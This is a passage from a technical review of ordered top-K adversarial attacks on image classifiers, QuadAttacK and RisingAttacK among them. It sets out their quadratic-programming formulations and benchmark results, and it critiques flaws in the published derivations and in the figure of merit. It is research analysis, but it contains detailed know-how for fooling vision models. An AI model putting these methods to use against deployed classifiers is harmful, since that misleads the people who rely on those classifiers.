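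In this example, the order breaks because a long step passes through a network that responds more strongly for some labels than for others, not because of the CW^K gradient alone. The break isn't permanent, because the loss after the bad step is 2 and the next gradient raises label 2 and lowers label 1. The objection is strongest when the attacker has few steps and has to make them long.

Paniagua and colleagues make the same criticism of adversarial distillation, but there the gradient on the logits helps keep the targets in order. When two targets have equal logits, and therefore equal probabilities, the one with the larger share in the attacker's distribution gets the stronger upward push. This holds for both directions of the KL divergence. Here too, only a long step through the network can put a lower-ranked target ahead of a higher-ranked one.

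### The order as a matrix

QuadAttacK keeps the order as a list of separate comparisons. Each comparison becomes one row of a matrix, D_T, with 1 for the label that must be ahead, −1 for the label that must be behind, and 0 elsewhere. For the targets 2, 3, 1 among five labels, the matrix is:

| Comparison | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 | Label 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 above 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
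| 3 above 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 above 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 above 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Multiplying a row of the matrix by the logits gives one label's lead over another. The attack succeeds when all the leads are positive. With the starting logits 1, 4, 3, 5 and 2, the leads are 1, 2, −4 and −1, so only the first two comparisons hold. For ImageNet, the matrix has 999 rows and 1,000 columns, and it depends only on the target list.

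### The nearest feature vector

The last layer of a classifier is linear. With v for the feature vector of the current image, the logits are A · v + b, where A has one row of weights per label and b holds one constant per label. QuadAttacK looks for the vector v* that solves

minimise ‖v* − v‖², subject to: every entry of D_T · (A · v* + b) is at least 0.2.

This is a quadratic programme, which minimises a squared quantity subject to linear conditions. Paniagua and colleagues call the 0.2 a slack variable, but it is a fixed margin. Without a margin, every lead would only have to be greater than zero, and there would be no nearest solution, because the attacker could always move a little closer to a tie. They found that 0.2 and other small values work.

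Because of the margin, QuadAttacK also requires slightly more than the order. A lead of 0.2 logits makes each target at least 1.22 times as probable as the next. With 20 targets, the first must lead the last by at least 3.8 logits, compared with 5.7 in adversarial distillation's recipe. The methods differ more at the end of the list, where the recipe puts the last target 4.3 logits above a label with no similarity to the targets, while QuadAttacK requires a lead of only 0.2.

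If the features are the logits themselves, the nearest vector that meets all four conditions in the five-label example is (3, 4, 3.2, 2.8, 2). From the starting values, label 1 rises by 2, label 3 rises by 0.2, label 4 falls by 2.2, and labels 2 and 5 stay where they are. CW^K raises all three targets equally, including label 2, which needs no increase once label 4 has fallen. The total move is 2.98 for the programme's solution and 3.81 for the single CW^K step of 1.1 in the earlier table.

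The programme is easy to solve because it is convex. If two feature vectors both meet the conditions, so does their midpoint, since its logits are the averages of theirs. The allowed vectors therefore form a single region without dents. If any vector meets the conditions, exactly one of the allowed vectors minimises the squared distance, and standard software finds it.

The same problem in pixel space isn't convex. The squared norm of the perturbation is just as simple, but the layers before the last one aren't linear, so two images can both give the required order while a blend of them doesn't. The allowed images may form many separate regions of irregular shape. A search can reach the edge of one region without revealing whether another lies closer to the clean image.

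Paniagua and colleagues also favour working with features because A encodes relations between classes. They write that if "cat" and "building" have separate representations, the programme will favour high scores for one or the other but not both. This can't be quite right, because the target list determines which scores must be high, and random lists often mix such labels. But A does specify how each change in the features affects all 1,000 logits, so the solver can find the smallest change that satisfies the whole list.

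When only one comparison fails, the solution has a simple form. If target t trails label r, the nearest solution moves the features along the difference between their two rows of A, by a distance of

(t's deficit + 0.2) / (length of that difference),

as long as the move upsets no other comparison. Two labels with similar rows therefore need a larger change than two labels with very different rows and the same gap between their logits. The gradient of CW^K pushes the features in the same direction in this case. The two methods differ when several comparisons fail at once, which suggests that QuadAttacK should gain little with one target and more with long lists.

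### From features back to pixels

The solution v* is a list of numbers, not an image, and there may be no image that produces it. ResNet-50's features, for example, are averages of values that the network has cut off at zero, so they are never negative, but the programme has no such condition. QuadAttacK uses v* only to decide which way to move. It takes one gradient step on the image to lower

λ · ‖v* − v(x + δ)‖ + ‖δ‖,

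where v(x + δ) is the feature vector of the changed image. It then clips the colour values to the range from 0 to 1, computes the new features, and solves a new programme from there. The formula uses the plain distance, although the accompanying text describes the squared one. With the plain distance, the pull on the features keeps its full strength until the features reach the goal, whereas with the squared distance it would fade on the way.

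Once the image has the right order with the required margin, v* equals the current feature vector and the first term is zero. The optimiser then has only the norm to minimise, so it shrinks the perturbation until a lead falls below 0.2 again. This keeps the search near the point where the order barely holds, as with CW^K. Paniagua and colleagues observe that unusual target lists often succeed without a substantial margin between neighbouring targets.

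QuadAttacK still uses a surrogate loss, a quantity that stands in for the order during optimisation, although Paniagua and colleagues say they have removed the need for one. Its surrogate is the distance from the current features to the nearest allowed ones, which is zero when the order holds with the margin and positive otherwise. QuadAttacK improves on CW^K by using a solver that handles all 999 comparisons together instead of adding up K separate deficits.

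QuadAttacK can also scramble a correct order, because its step passes through the same network. In the example with perpendicular pixel gradients, with half the squared distance as the loss and a step of 0.2, label 1's score rises from 1 to 4.6 and the ranking becomes 1, 4, 2, 3, 5. The next quadratic programme starts from that ranking and corrects it, as the next CW^K gradient would.

### Test images and the meaning of "best" and "worst"

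Paniagua and colleagues tested QuadAttacK on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers, ViT-B and the smaller DEiT-S. They chose one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, using only images that all four networks classify correctly, and drew five random target lists for each image. They reran CW^K and adversarial distillation on the same images. The success rates below are means over the 5,000 attempts.

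They also report "best" and "worst" rates, but these can't mean the same as in 2020. The figures for CW^K with five targets at 9×30 on ResNet-50 show the difference:

| | Best (%) | Mean (%) | Worst (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and Wu | 75.8 | 29.3 | 0.7 |
| Paniagua and colleagues, 2023 | 44.7 | 42.2 | 40.8 |

Zhang and Wu's best case apparently counts an image if the attack works with any of its five target lists, and their worst case only if it works with all five. Under that rule, the 2023 figures would mean that for almost every image the attack worked with all five lists or with none. Paniagua and colleagues much more likely computed one success rate over all 1,000 images for each of the five sets of lists and reported the highest and the lowest. Chance alone would then separate the two by about 3.6 percentage points, and the actual gap is 3.9. Their "worst" rates therefore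 don't describe hard target lists and aren't comparable with Zhang and Wu's worst case.

### Results with one to ten targets

With one target and a single try of 30 steps, all three attacks succeed at least 98.8% of the time on every network. QuadAttacK's perturbations are smaller than adversarial distillation's on three of the networks, most clearly on DEiT-S (an average ℓ2 norm of 1.08 against 1.36). On ViT-B they are slightly larger (1.52 against 1.45).

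With five targets at 9×30, QuadAttacK has the highest success rate on all four networks. The improvement over adversarial distillation is small on the convolutional networks, from 95.0% to 99.5% on ResNet-50 and from 96.9% to 99.3% on DenseNet-121. It is much larger on the transformers, where success rises from 72.7% to 95.3% on DEiT-S and from 45.8% to 75.3% on ViT-B.

Ten targets separate the methods further.

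| Network | Budget | CW^K success (%) | Distillation success (%) | QuadAttacK success (%) | Distillation ℓ2 | QuadAttacK ℓ2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 1×60 | 0 | 10.0 | 99.8 | 5.21 | 5.06 |
| ResNet-50 | 9×60 | 0 | 20.2 | 99.9 | 4.53 | 1.94 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1×60 | 13.9 | 51.1 | 99.6 | 4.76 | 4.63 |
| DenseNet-121 | 9×60 | 44.7 | 66.5 | 99.8 | 3.67 | 1.59 |
| ViT-B | 1×60 | 0 | 0 | 84.8 | – | 5.08 |
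| ViT-B | 9×60 | 0 | 6.9 | 98.0 | 4.56 | 3.33 |
| DEiT-S | 1×60 | 0 | 5.3 | 97.8 | 3.97 | 3.76 |
| DEiT-S | 9×60 | 3.3 | 11.2 | 99.8 | 2.76 | 1.95 |

In Paniagua and colleagues' own results, adversarial distillation succeeded in about half of the ten-target attempts on DenseNet-121 with a budget of 1×60. This contradicts their statement that the older attacks completely fail at ten or more targets with that budget. QuadAttacK still has a very large advantage on all four networks. At 9×60 it also needs much smaller perturbations, although its average covers many attempts on which adversarial distillation failed.

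QuadAttacK's success rate still depends on the number of steps, especially against the transformers. With ten targets and nine tries of 30 steps, it succeeds 99.3% of the time on ResNet-50 but only 42.3% on DEiT-S and 5.5% on ViT-B. Doubling the steps per try to 60 raises the rate on ViT-B to 98.0%.

### Results with 15 and 20 targets

In one example with 15 targets, ResNet-50's top five classes for a photograph are beaver, mink, otter, weasel and platypus, followed by ten other animals. The target list starts with oystercatcher, desktop computer, shovel, bib and crane. The next table gives QuadAttacK's results for lists of this length and longer, with a single try of 60 steps.

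| Network | 15 targets: success (%) | 15 targets: ℓ2 | 20 targets: success (%) | 20 targets: ℓ2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 94.0 | 6.44 | 25.5 | 7.74 |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.5 | 6.18 | 91.8 | 7.80 |
| ViT-B | 70.6 | 6.28 | 59.6 | 8.65 |
| DEiT-S | 93.1 | 5.55 | 75.0 | 7.04 |

CW^K and adversarial distillation never succeeded at either length with this budget. Paniagua and colleagues didn't test them with nine tries or longer runs on these lists, so the 2023 results show only that the older attacks fail at 60 steps.

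The sharp drop on ResNet-50 between 15 and 20 targets may also come from the budget. With 15 targets, QuadAttacK's success on that network was 32.7% after 30 steps and 94.0% after 60. A list of 20 could follow the same course with more steps, but the 2023 experiments stop at 60. (The 2025 paper on RisingAttacK reruns QuadAttacK alongside its successor on lists of up to 30.)

With 20 targets, the largest change a perturbation makes to any colour value averages 18 to 24 of the 255 steps, depending on the network. This is two to three times the common cap of eight.

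### How even the comparison is

All three attacks used the same images, learning rates and optimiser reset after warm-up. Paniagua and colleagues say the reset helped QuadAttacK most, but they give no results without it, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the reset rather than the quadratic programme.

The weight λ may also make the comparison unfair. QuadAttacK's distance between feature vectors is much larger in scale than losses computed from logits or probabilities. For one target, Paniagua and colleagues compensate by setting λ to 0.5 for QuadAttacK and 5 for the other two attacks. For five or more targets, they use 10 for all three in single-try runs, which gives success more weight relative to perturbation size in QuadAttacK than in the others. This would tend to raise QuadAttacK's success rate and enlarge its perturbations. But with ten targets, its perturbations are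 slightly smaller than adversarial distillation's at 1×60, and the gap in success remains at 9×60, where the attacker tries nine values of λ. The choice of λ therefore can't explain most of QuadAttacK's advantage.

The experiments don't test the two objections separately either. QuadAttacK replaces the hand-written loss and moves the search into feature space at the same time. Solving for the nearest logits instead, without the matrix A, would show how much each change contributes, but Paniagua and colleagues don't report that experiment.

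### What the programme costs in time

Comparing the two attacks at equal numbers of steps favours QuadAttacK, because each of its steps includes solving a quadratic programme with 999 conditions. Even with qpth, a solver that handles many images at once on a graphics processor, QuadAttacK ran only 2.47 steps per second on ResNet-50, while adversarial distillation ran 32.02. In the time QuadAttacK takes for 60 steps, adversarial distillation can do about 778.

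The next table gives all ResNet-50 budgets in adversarial distillation steps. The 9×100 and 9×1000 rows are Zhang and Wu's original results. These are only a rough guide, because their experiments used different images, had no reset after warm-up, and may have used different network weights.

| Targets | Attack and budget | Time, in distillation steps | Success (%) | ℓ2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
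| 5 | Distillation, 9×30 | 270 | 95.0 | 1.93 |
| 5 | QuadAttacK, 1×30 | 389 | 93.8 | 2.54 |
| 5 | QuadAttacK, 9×30 | 3,500 | 99.5 | 1.61 |
| 5 | Distillation, 9×1000 | 9,000 | 100 | 1.35 |
| 10 | QuadAttacK, 1×30 | 389 | 95.8 | 5.78 |
| 10 | Distillation, 9×60 | 540 | 20.2 | 4.53 |
| 10 | QuadAttacK, 1×60 | 778 | 99.8 | 5.06 |
| 10 | Distillation, 9×100 | 900 | 51.2 | 6.14 |
| 10 | QuadAttacK, 9×60 | 7,000 | 99.9 | 1.94 |
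| 10 | Distillation, 9×1000 | 9,000 | 98.4 | 3.45 |

With five targets, QuadAttacK loses its advantage at small budgets, where nine short tries of adversarial distillation take less time than one try of QuadAttacK, succeed slightly more often and change the image less. With ten targets, QuadAttacK stays well ahead. It succeeds on 95.8% of attempts in less time than adversarial distillation needs to succeed on 20.2%, and with the largest budgets its average perturbation is 44% smaller. The fairest test of the 1×60 result would be a single run of adversarial distillation with about 778 steps and the same reset, but neither paper includes one.

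QuadAttacK's extra time matters less on ViT-B, where it ran 2.96 steps per second, about a quarter of adversarial distillation's 11.86. The solver added about 0.25 seconds per step there, compared with 0.37 on ResNet-50. Paniagua and colleagues infer that it converges faster on ViT-B, though that network's feature vector is also shorter (768 numbers instead of 2,048). With ten targets, 60 QuadAttacK steps on ViT-B take as long as 240 steps of adversarial distillation and succeed 84.8% of the time. Even 540 steps of adversarial distillation succeed only 6.9% of the time.

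Paniagua and colleagues expect the ratio to approach one as networks grow, because the forward and backward passes will then take up most of the time. They also suggest starting each programme from the previous step's solution, which they think would remove nearly all of the solver's overhead, but they left this for future work. They also note that the images don't transfer easily to other networks, because the attack fits them to one network's feature space.

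## RisingAttacK: solving for the order in the image itself

QuadAttacK finds the smallest change to a network's features and then adjusts the image to try to produce that change. The smallest change to the features needn't come from the smallest change to the image, because the layers in between amplify some changes and dampen others. In 2025, Paniagua and colleagues published RisingAttacK, which sets up a similar quadratic programme with the image's colour values as the unknowns. The name comes from "right singular vectors", a term from linear algebra.

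### A linear stand-in for the network

The required order is a linear condition on the features but not on the pixels. RisingAttacK makes it linear by replacing the network, for one step at a time, with its first-order approximation at the current image x′:

z(x′ + s) ≈ z(x′) + J · s.

Here s is the step and J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per label and one column per colour value. Row j is the pixel gradient ∇z(j). If label a has to lead label b by a margin m, the condition on the step is

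(∇z(a) − ∇z(b)) · s ≥ m − (z(a) − z(b)).

The left side is the change in a's lead, and the right side is the part of the lead still missing. Paniagua and colleagues call the stacked gradient differences for all the comparisons the adversarial Jacobian, written R below. The attack uses a general method called sequential quadratic programming. It looks for the shortest step s that meets every condition, takes that step, computes a new approximation at the resulting image, and solves again.

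In the five-label example from the discussion of QuadAttacK, where the target order is 2, 3, 1, the shortest step with a margin of 0.05 changes the logits from 1, 4, 3, 5 and 2 to 4.15, 4.25, 4.2, 4.1 and 2. The extended Carlini-Wagner loss (CW^K) reached the same logits in seven small steps, but a single long step scrambled the order. The programme reaches them in one step because it accounts for how strongly each logit responds to the pixels. The example favours the method because its network is exactly linear. On a real network, the linear approximation gets worse as the step gets longer.

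### Condensing the conditions

With 1,000 labels there are 999 comparisons, and computing every row of J takes 1,000 backward passes per step. RisingAttacK therefore keeps only the K targets, the 5K highest-scoring other labels, and one number that stands for the rest. That makes 6K + 1 values, or 31 for five targets and 181 for thirty. (The published example gives 101 values for 20 targets, but the formula gives 121.)

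The number for the remaining labels is an average of their logits, weighted by their softmax probabilities. Unlike a true maximum, it doesn't switch abruptly from one label to another, but it can be far below the maximum. With five targets, it covers 970 labels. If one of them had a logit of 3 and the other 969 had 0, the average would be 0.06. This matters little at the start of a step, because all 970 rank below the 25 rivals that the attack tracks individually. A label that jumps up during a step joins those rivals in the next step.

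The published conditions form a chain in which each of the 6K + 1 values must exceed the next. One part of the chain puts the targets in the desired order. The rest requires the 5K rivals to keep their current order, which the attacker doesn't need. Paniagua and colleagues had criticised adversarial distillation for imposing an order on labels outside the list, and RisingAttacK does the same, although it sorts the rivals again at every step. Comparing the last target directly with each rival would take the same number of conditions and let the rivals change order.

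### Why singular vectors appear

A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple, independent parts. Each right singular vector of the adversarial Jacobian is a pattern of pixel changes, perpendicular to all the others, and its singular value measures how strongly a change along that pattern moves the leads. Since there are 6K conditions, at most 6K patterns have a singular value above zero. In the linear approximation, a change perpendicular to all of those patterns has no effect on any lead.

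The shortest step is always a combination of these patterns. Any successful step can be split into a part made of the patterns and a part perpendicular to them. The perpendicular part changes no lead but adds to the length, so removing it gives a shorter step that meets the same conditions. RisingAttacK can therefore search for 6K coefficients (120 for 20 targets) instead of 150,528 colour changes.

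This saving makes the programme practical, but we learn little about neural networks from it. The full title of the 2025 paper describes adversarial perturbations as formed by iteratively learning linear combinations of right singular vectors. For a single step, this result holds for any matrix and any linear conditions, so it would hold equally for a network with random weights. It also depends on measuring the step by its ℓ2 norm, since the smallest step by the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm generally lies outside the span of the patterns.

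If successful ordered attacks relied mainly on the few patterns with the largest singular values, we would learn something about networks, but Paniagua and colleagues don't report how the coefficients are distributed. They suggest that defenders could strengthen a network along its most sensitive directions, but leave this for future work.

Evidence of that kind exists for other attacks. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) reports experiments in which adversarial perturbations aligned with the dominant singular vectors. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on BlackBox Models* (2022) derives a close relation between the best direction for each step and the right singular vectors of a known network's Jacobian. So the link between singular vectors and attacks predates RisingAttacK, which applies it to a ranking.

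An ordered attack may follow the dominant patterns less closely, because its target list determines which leads must change. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) makes a related point about networks used in place of numerical solvers. An attack that only had to maximise the change in the output would follow the top singular vector, but growth in the loss also depends on the current error, and finite steps add non-linear effects.

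### The older attacks use the same directions

The gradient of the distillation loss, Σ g(j) · ∇z(j), is also a combination of differences between pixel gradients, because its weights g(j) sum to zero for both orders of the KL divergence. In the usual form, g(j) = p̂(j) − P(j), and both distributions sum to 1, so the weights cancel. In the printed form, the weighted logarithms sum to KL(p̂‖P), which the formula then subtracts.

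Number the labels from 1 to 1,000, with the targets first, and let h(i) = g(1) + … + g(i). Then

Σ g(j) · ∇z(j) = h(1) · (∇z(1) − ∇z(2)) + h(2) · (∇z(2) − ∇z(3)) + … + h(999) · (∇z(999) − ∇z(1000)).

No term is left over at the end because h(1000) is zero. In the earlier three-label example, the weights in the usual form were 0.96 for the true label, −0.54 for the first target and −0.42 for the second. The same gradient can be written as 0.96 times the difference between the true label and the first target, plus 0.42 times the difference between the first target and the second.

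Each bracket in the sum is a difference that is either in the full adversarial Jacobian, which covers all 1,000 logits, or can be derived from it. The gradient of the distillation loss therefore lies in the span of that matrix's right singular vectors. The same is true for any loss that stays the same when all logits rise by the same amount, including CW^K. QuadAttacK's loss gradient also lies in this span, because its programme moves the features along differences between rows of the last layer's weights, and back-propagation turns these into differences between pixel gradients.

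The attacks differ in how they choose the coefficients. Adversarial distillation gets them from a formula that compares probabilities, while RisingAttacK solves for them, accounting for the strength of each pixel gradient and its overlap with the others. RisingAttacK can therefore take a longer step without overshooting, at least while the approximation holds.

The shared span covers only the loss. In adversarial distillation, the norm term also pulls the image towards the clean one, and the tanh conversion and Adam optimiser rescale individual colour values, so the final perturbation can lie outside the span.

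### A gap in the printed derivation

Paniagua and colleagues rewrite the programme in terms of the singular vectors, and one step of the rewriting is not valid in general. Let r be the list of missing leads, including the margins, so that the conditions are R · s ≥ r. (They reverse the signs and use ≤, which doesn't affect the argument.) With R = UΣVᵀ and s = Vε, the conditions become

UΣε ≥ r.

The next line multiplies both sides by Uᵀ to get Σε ≥ Uᵀr. This step is valid for equations but not generally for inequalities, because multiplying by Uᵀ can subtract one condition from another, and the result may be false even when both conditions are true. For example, 5 ≥ 3 and 4 ≥ 1, but subtracting the second from the first gives 1 ≥ 2. The two versions are equivalent for every r only if Uᵀ just reorders the conditions, which would require the rows of the adversarial Jacobian to be mutually perpendicular.

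For example, suppose there are two colour values and the conditions are 2s₁ + s₂ ≥ 4 and 2s₁ − s₂ ≥ 0. The shortest step is (1.6, 0.8), with a length of 1.79. The right singular vectors are the two axes, but their signs are arbitrary, because flipping the signs of a right singular vector and its partner in U leaves R unchanged. The rewritten conditions depend on which signs are chosen.

| Signs of the singular vectors | Rewritten conditions | Shortest step | Original conditions met? |
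| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both positive | s₁ ≥ 1, s₂ ≥ 2 | (1, 2) | yes, with a length of 2.24 |
| second flipped | s₁ ≥ 1, s₂ ≤ 2 | (1, 0) | no |
| first flipped | s₁ ≤ 1, s₂ ≥ 2 | (0, 2) | no |
| both flipped | s₁ ≤ 1, s₂ ≤ 2 | (0, 0) | no |

Keeping U on the left is an easy fix. The resulting optimization problem has the same few unknowns and conditions, and a standard solver can handle it. The code used in the experiments may well do this, since Paniagua and colleagues recommend a solver, and the printed version doesn't need one because it splits into separate limits on single coefficients. Their released code would show which version they ran. The reported success rates don't depend on the derivation, because they count rankings that the real networks returned.

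### Two reference points and a clipping rule

The programme measures distance from a point that Paniagua and colleagues call the anchor. If the anchor is the current image, each step is as short as possible and the attack reaches the required order quickly, but nothing pulls the image back towards the clean one. If the anchor is the clean image, the programme minimises the whole perturbation, but early in the attack this can greatly delay the first success.

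RisingAttacK starts with the current image as its anchor and switches to the clean image after a success, to shrink the perturbation. If too many steps then pass without another success, it switches back. This alternation replaces the weight λ in the older attacks, so there is no set of λ values to try. The budget is 30 or 60 steps.

The published formulas also compute the linear approximation at the anchor. If the code followed them literally, every step anchored at the clean image would solve the same optimisation problem and return the same answer. The code probably computes the approximation at the current image, as the accompanying text describes.

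After solving the programme, the attack finds the 99.5th percentile of the absolute changes to the colour values and clips every larger change to that size, which affects about 750 values in a 224 × 224 image. Paniagua and colleagues added this rule because a few extreme values were driving up the ℓ∞ norm. They suspect that the linear approximation is inaccurate at those values, but don't test this. The clipped step no longer lies exactly in the span of the singular vectors. A final clip keeps every colour value between 0 and 1.

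### Results after 60 steps

Paniagua and colleagues compared RisingAttacK only with QuadAttacK and didn't rerun adversarial distillation or CW^K. They attacked ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ViT-B and DEiT-B with lists of 1 to 30 random targets. The table gives averages over five lists for each of 1,000 images, with the swapped ℓ1 and ℓ2 headings corrected. Times are in seconds per image.

| Network | Targets | RisingAttacK success (%) | QuadAttacK success (%) | RisingAttacK ℓ2 | QuadAttacK ℓ2 | RisingAttacK time | QuadAttacK time |
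| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 0.61 | 1.44 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 5 | 95.6 | 99.7 | 1.15 | 4.00 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 3.75 | 10.09 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 30 | 66.4 | 20.8 | 7.03 | 11.81 | 17.0 | 3.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.70 | 1.52 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 5 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 1.22 | 3.97 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
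| DenseNet-121 | 20 | 98.1 | 83.4 | 5.99 | 11.63 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 30 | 40.7 | 0 | 14.73 | – | 20.3 | 4.5 |
| ViT-B | 1 | 93.9 | 100.0 | 0.44 | 1.57 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| ViT-B | 5 | 57.1 | 99.8 | 1.17 | 3.64 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| ViT-B | 20 | 98.6 | 78.3 | 3.76 | 7.91 | 15.8 | 5.0 |
| ViT-B | 30 | 95.3 | 32.7 | 9.73 | 9.67 | 43.4 | 5.2 |
| DEiT-B | 1 | 97.9 | 100 | 0.33 | 1.39 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| DEiT-B | 5 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 1.06 | 3.40 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
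| DEiT-B | 20 | 99.6 | 96.1 | 2.92 | 7.70 | 15.8 | 4.2 |
| DEiT-B | 30 | 51.5 | 6.4 | 9.44 | 9.37 | 43.4 | 4.2 |

RisingAttacK's advantage over QuadAttacK in success rate is largest for long target lists. With 30 targets, RisingAttacK succeeds more than three times as often as QuadAttacK on ResNet-50 and nearly three times as often on ViT-B. On DenseNet-121, it succeeds in 40.7% of attempts and QuadAttacK in none. At 10 and 15 targets, RisingAttacK succeeds at least 98.7% of the time on every network, while QuadAttacK's rate ranges from 84.0% to 99.9%.

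In the 28 combinations of network and list length at 60 steps, RisingAttacK has a higher success rate than QuadAttacK in 20, a lower one in 7, and the same rate in one. Three of the losses are smaller than half a percentage point. The other four are all on short lists: five targets on ResNet-50, one and five on ViT-B, and one on DEiT-B. Paniagua and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the attack "consistently" surpasses QuadAttacK, and they claim in their lay summary that it has higher success rates and lower norms across all four networks and list lengths from 1 to 30.

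The perturbations are much smaller than QuadAttacK's in most settings. RisingAttacK's average ℓ∞ norm stays below the common cap of 8/255 for up to 20 targets on ResNet-50 and DEiT-B, 15 on ViT-B and 10 on DenseNet-121. QuadAttacK's average stays below it for at most five targets on any of the four models. These are averages, so individual images can exceed the cap.

### The failure with five targets on ViT-B

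RisingAttacK's worst loss, on ViT-B with five targets, can't come from a lack of suitable images. It failed in 43% of those attempts but succeeded in 99.4% of attempts with ten targets. Paniagua and colleagues drew lists of 30 labels, and the shorter lists appear to be the opening parts of the longer ones. An image that ranks ten targets correctly also ranks the first five correctly, so a solution to the five-target problem existed in nearly all attempts.

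They were good solutions too, because the ten-target perturbations have an average ℓ2 norm of 1.99. QuadAttacK's average for only five targets is 3.64.

Running the attack longer doesn't seem to help, since the five-target success rate on ViT-B was 59.8% after 30 steps and 57.1% after 60. One possible cause is the number of rivals that the attack tracks individually. Paniagua and colleagues always used five per target, which gives 25 rivals for five targets and 50 for ten. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other transformer, DEiT-B, doesn't have the same problem at 60 steps. Trying 50 rivals with a five-target list would test this directly.

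### The figure of merit

To combine success and perturbation size, Paniagua and colleagues define a figure of merit (FoM):

FoM = (RisingAttacK's success rate / QuadAttacK's) × the average of (QuadAttacK's norm / RisingAttacK's) over the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

The RisingAttacK paper multiplies the ratio of the two attacks' success rates by the average ratio of their perturbation norms, and counts any result above 1 as an overall win for RisingAttacK. For ViT-B with five targets, the success rates are 57.12% for RisingAttacK and 99.80% for QuadAttacK, a ratio of 0.572. QuadAttacK's norms are larger by factors of 3.86 for ℓ1, 3.13 for ℓ2 and 2.25 for ℓ∞, which average 3.08. The product is 1.76.

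So an attack that fails in 43% of attempts gets a better figure of merit than one that fails in 0.2%. At these norms, the two attacks would tie only if RisingAttacK's success rate fell to 32.4%. The norms may also favor the less successful attack, because each attack's norm is averaged over only its own successes. Paniagua and colleagues warn that norms are comparable only when success rates are similar, but the figure of merit combines norms with success rates however much the rates differ.

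Very low success rates also distort the figure of merit. With 20 targets and 30 steps on ViT-B, RisingAttacK succeeded in 49.6% of attempts and QuadAttacK in 2 of 5,000, which gives a figure of 1,611. One more success for QuadAttacK would have reduced that by about a third. When the competing attack never succeeds, the figure is infinite by definition. RisingAttacK gets an infinite score on ResNet-50 with 30 targets and 30 steps, where it succeeded in 11 of 5,000 attempts.

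Other evaluations keep the information separate. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) plots robustness against perturbation size, using the smallest perturbation that an attack finds for each input. A similar curve for ordered attacks would show how often each one succeeds within any given norm. On ViT-B with five targets, RisingAttacK would probably succeed more often for small perturbations and QuadAttacK for large ones. *AttackBench* (2024) ranks gradient-based attacks by how close they come to the smallest perturbation and also considers how many queries they use, whereas the figure of merit ignores computation.

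### The cost of a step

Each step of RisingAttacK takes more computation as the target list grows, because it needs the pixel gradients of 6K + 1 values, whereas a step of adversarial distillation needs one gradient. With 30 targets on ViT-B, 60 steps take 43.4 seconds per image, compared with 5.2 for QuadAttacK. QuadAttacK could run about 500 steps in that time, but Paniagua and colleagues don't report how well it would do. With one target, RisingAttacK is faster than QuadAttacK on all four networks, by a factor of almost nine on ResNet-50.

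QuadAttacK also appears to have run with a single λ, which makes its perturbations larger than necessary. In the 2023 experiments, trying nine values of λ for 60 steps each sharply reduced their average ℓ2 norm. Those older results for ten targets can be compared with the new ones, though the settings differed and the images may have too.

| Network | QuadAttacK, 9×60: success (%) | QuadAttacK, 9×60: ℓ2 | RisingAttacK, 60 steps: success (%) | RisingAttacK, 60 steps: ℓ2 |
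| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 99.9 | 1.94 | 99.4 | 2.08 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.8 | 1.59 | 100 | 2.69 |
| ViT-B | 98.0 | 3.33 | 99.4 | 1.99 |

On the two convolutional networks, searching over λ removes RisingAttacK's advantage in perturbation size. But the search takes nine times as many steps, so RisingAttacK still reaches a similar result much sooner on ResNet-50.

A comparison with Zhang and Wu's adversarial distillation is rougher still. With ten targets at 9×1000 on ResNet-50, adversarial distillation succeeded 98.4% of the time with an average ℓ2 norm of 3.45, using 9,000 gradients per image. RisingAttacK did better on both measures with 3,660 gradients (60 steps of 61 each). With five targets, adversarial distillation succeeded every time at an average norm of 1.35, whereas RisingAttacK succeeded 95.6% of the time at 1.15. Solving for the coefficients seems to help most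 when the target list is long, but nobody appears to have run the two attacks side by side.

### Since RisingAttacK

North Carolina State University's *New Attack Can Make AI ‘See’ Whatever You Want* announced that the code was public and that the team was testing the attack on other systems, such as large language models. It also describes a first stage in which the program identifies all the visual features in an image and picks out the important ones. The published algorithm has no such stage and works with patterns of pixel changes, which don't have to correspond to anything a person would call a feature.

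As of October 2026, there seems to be no later ordered top-K attack and no independent replication of RisingAttacK. The most similar recent attacks solve easier or different problems. *GSBA^K* (2025) describes an opaque-box attack that uses only the probabilities a classifier returns, and its targeted version only has to make K chosen labels the top K predictions, in any order.

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) sets up a quadratic programme for a single target in a network that first scores human-readable concepts and then classifies from those scores. As in QuadAttacK, the last stage is linear, so the conditions need no approximation. When many classes compete, the proposed shortcut solves the conditions as if they were equations. This can make the change larger than necessary, because it reduces leads that exceed the required margin to exactly that margin. When there are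 more conditions than concepts, the shortcut can also leave some conditions unmet, much as the printed version of RisingAttacK's programme can.

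## Whether these attacks carry over to other networks

No one seems to have published how often an ordered top-K attack computed on one network also works on another. The success rates for adversarial distillation, QuadAttacK and RisingAttacK were all measured on the same network used to compute the attack. Attacks with simpler goals transfer at rates from zero to almost 100%, and the pattern of those results suggests that ordered attacks would transfer poorly.

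### What counts as transfer

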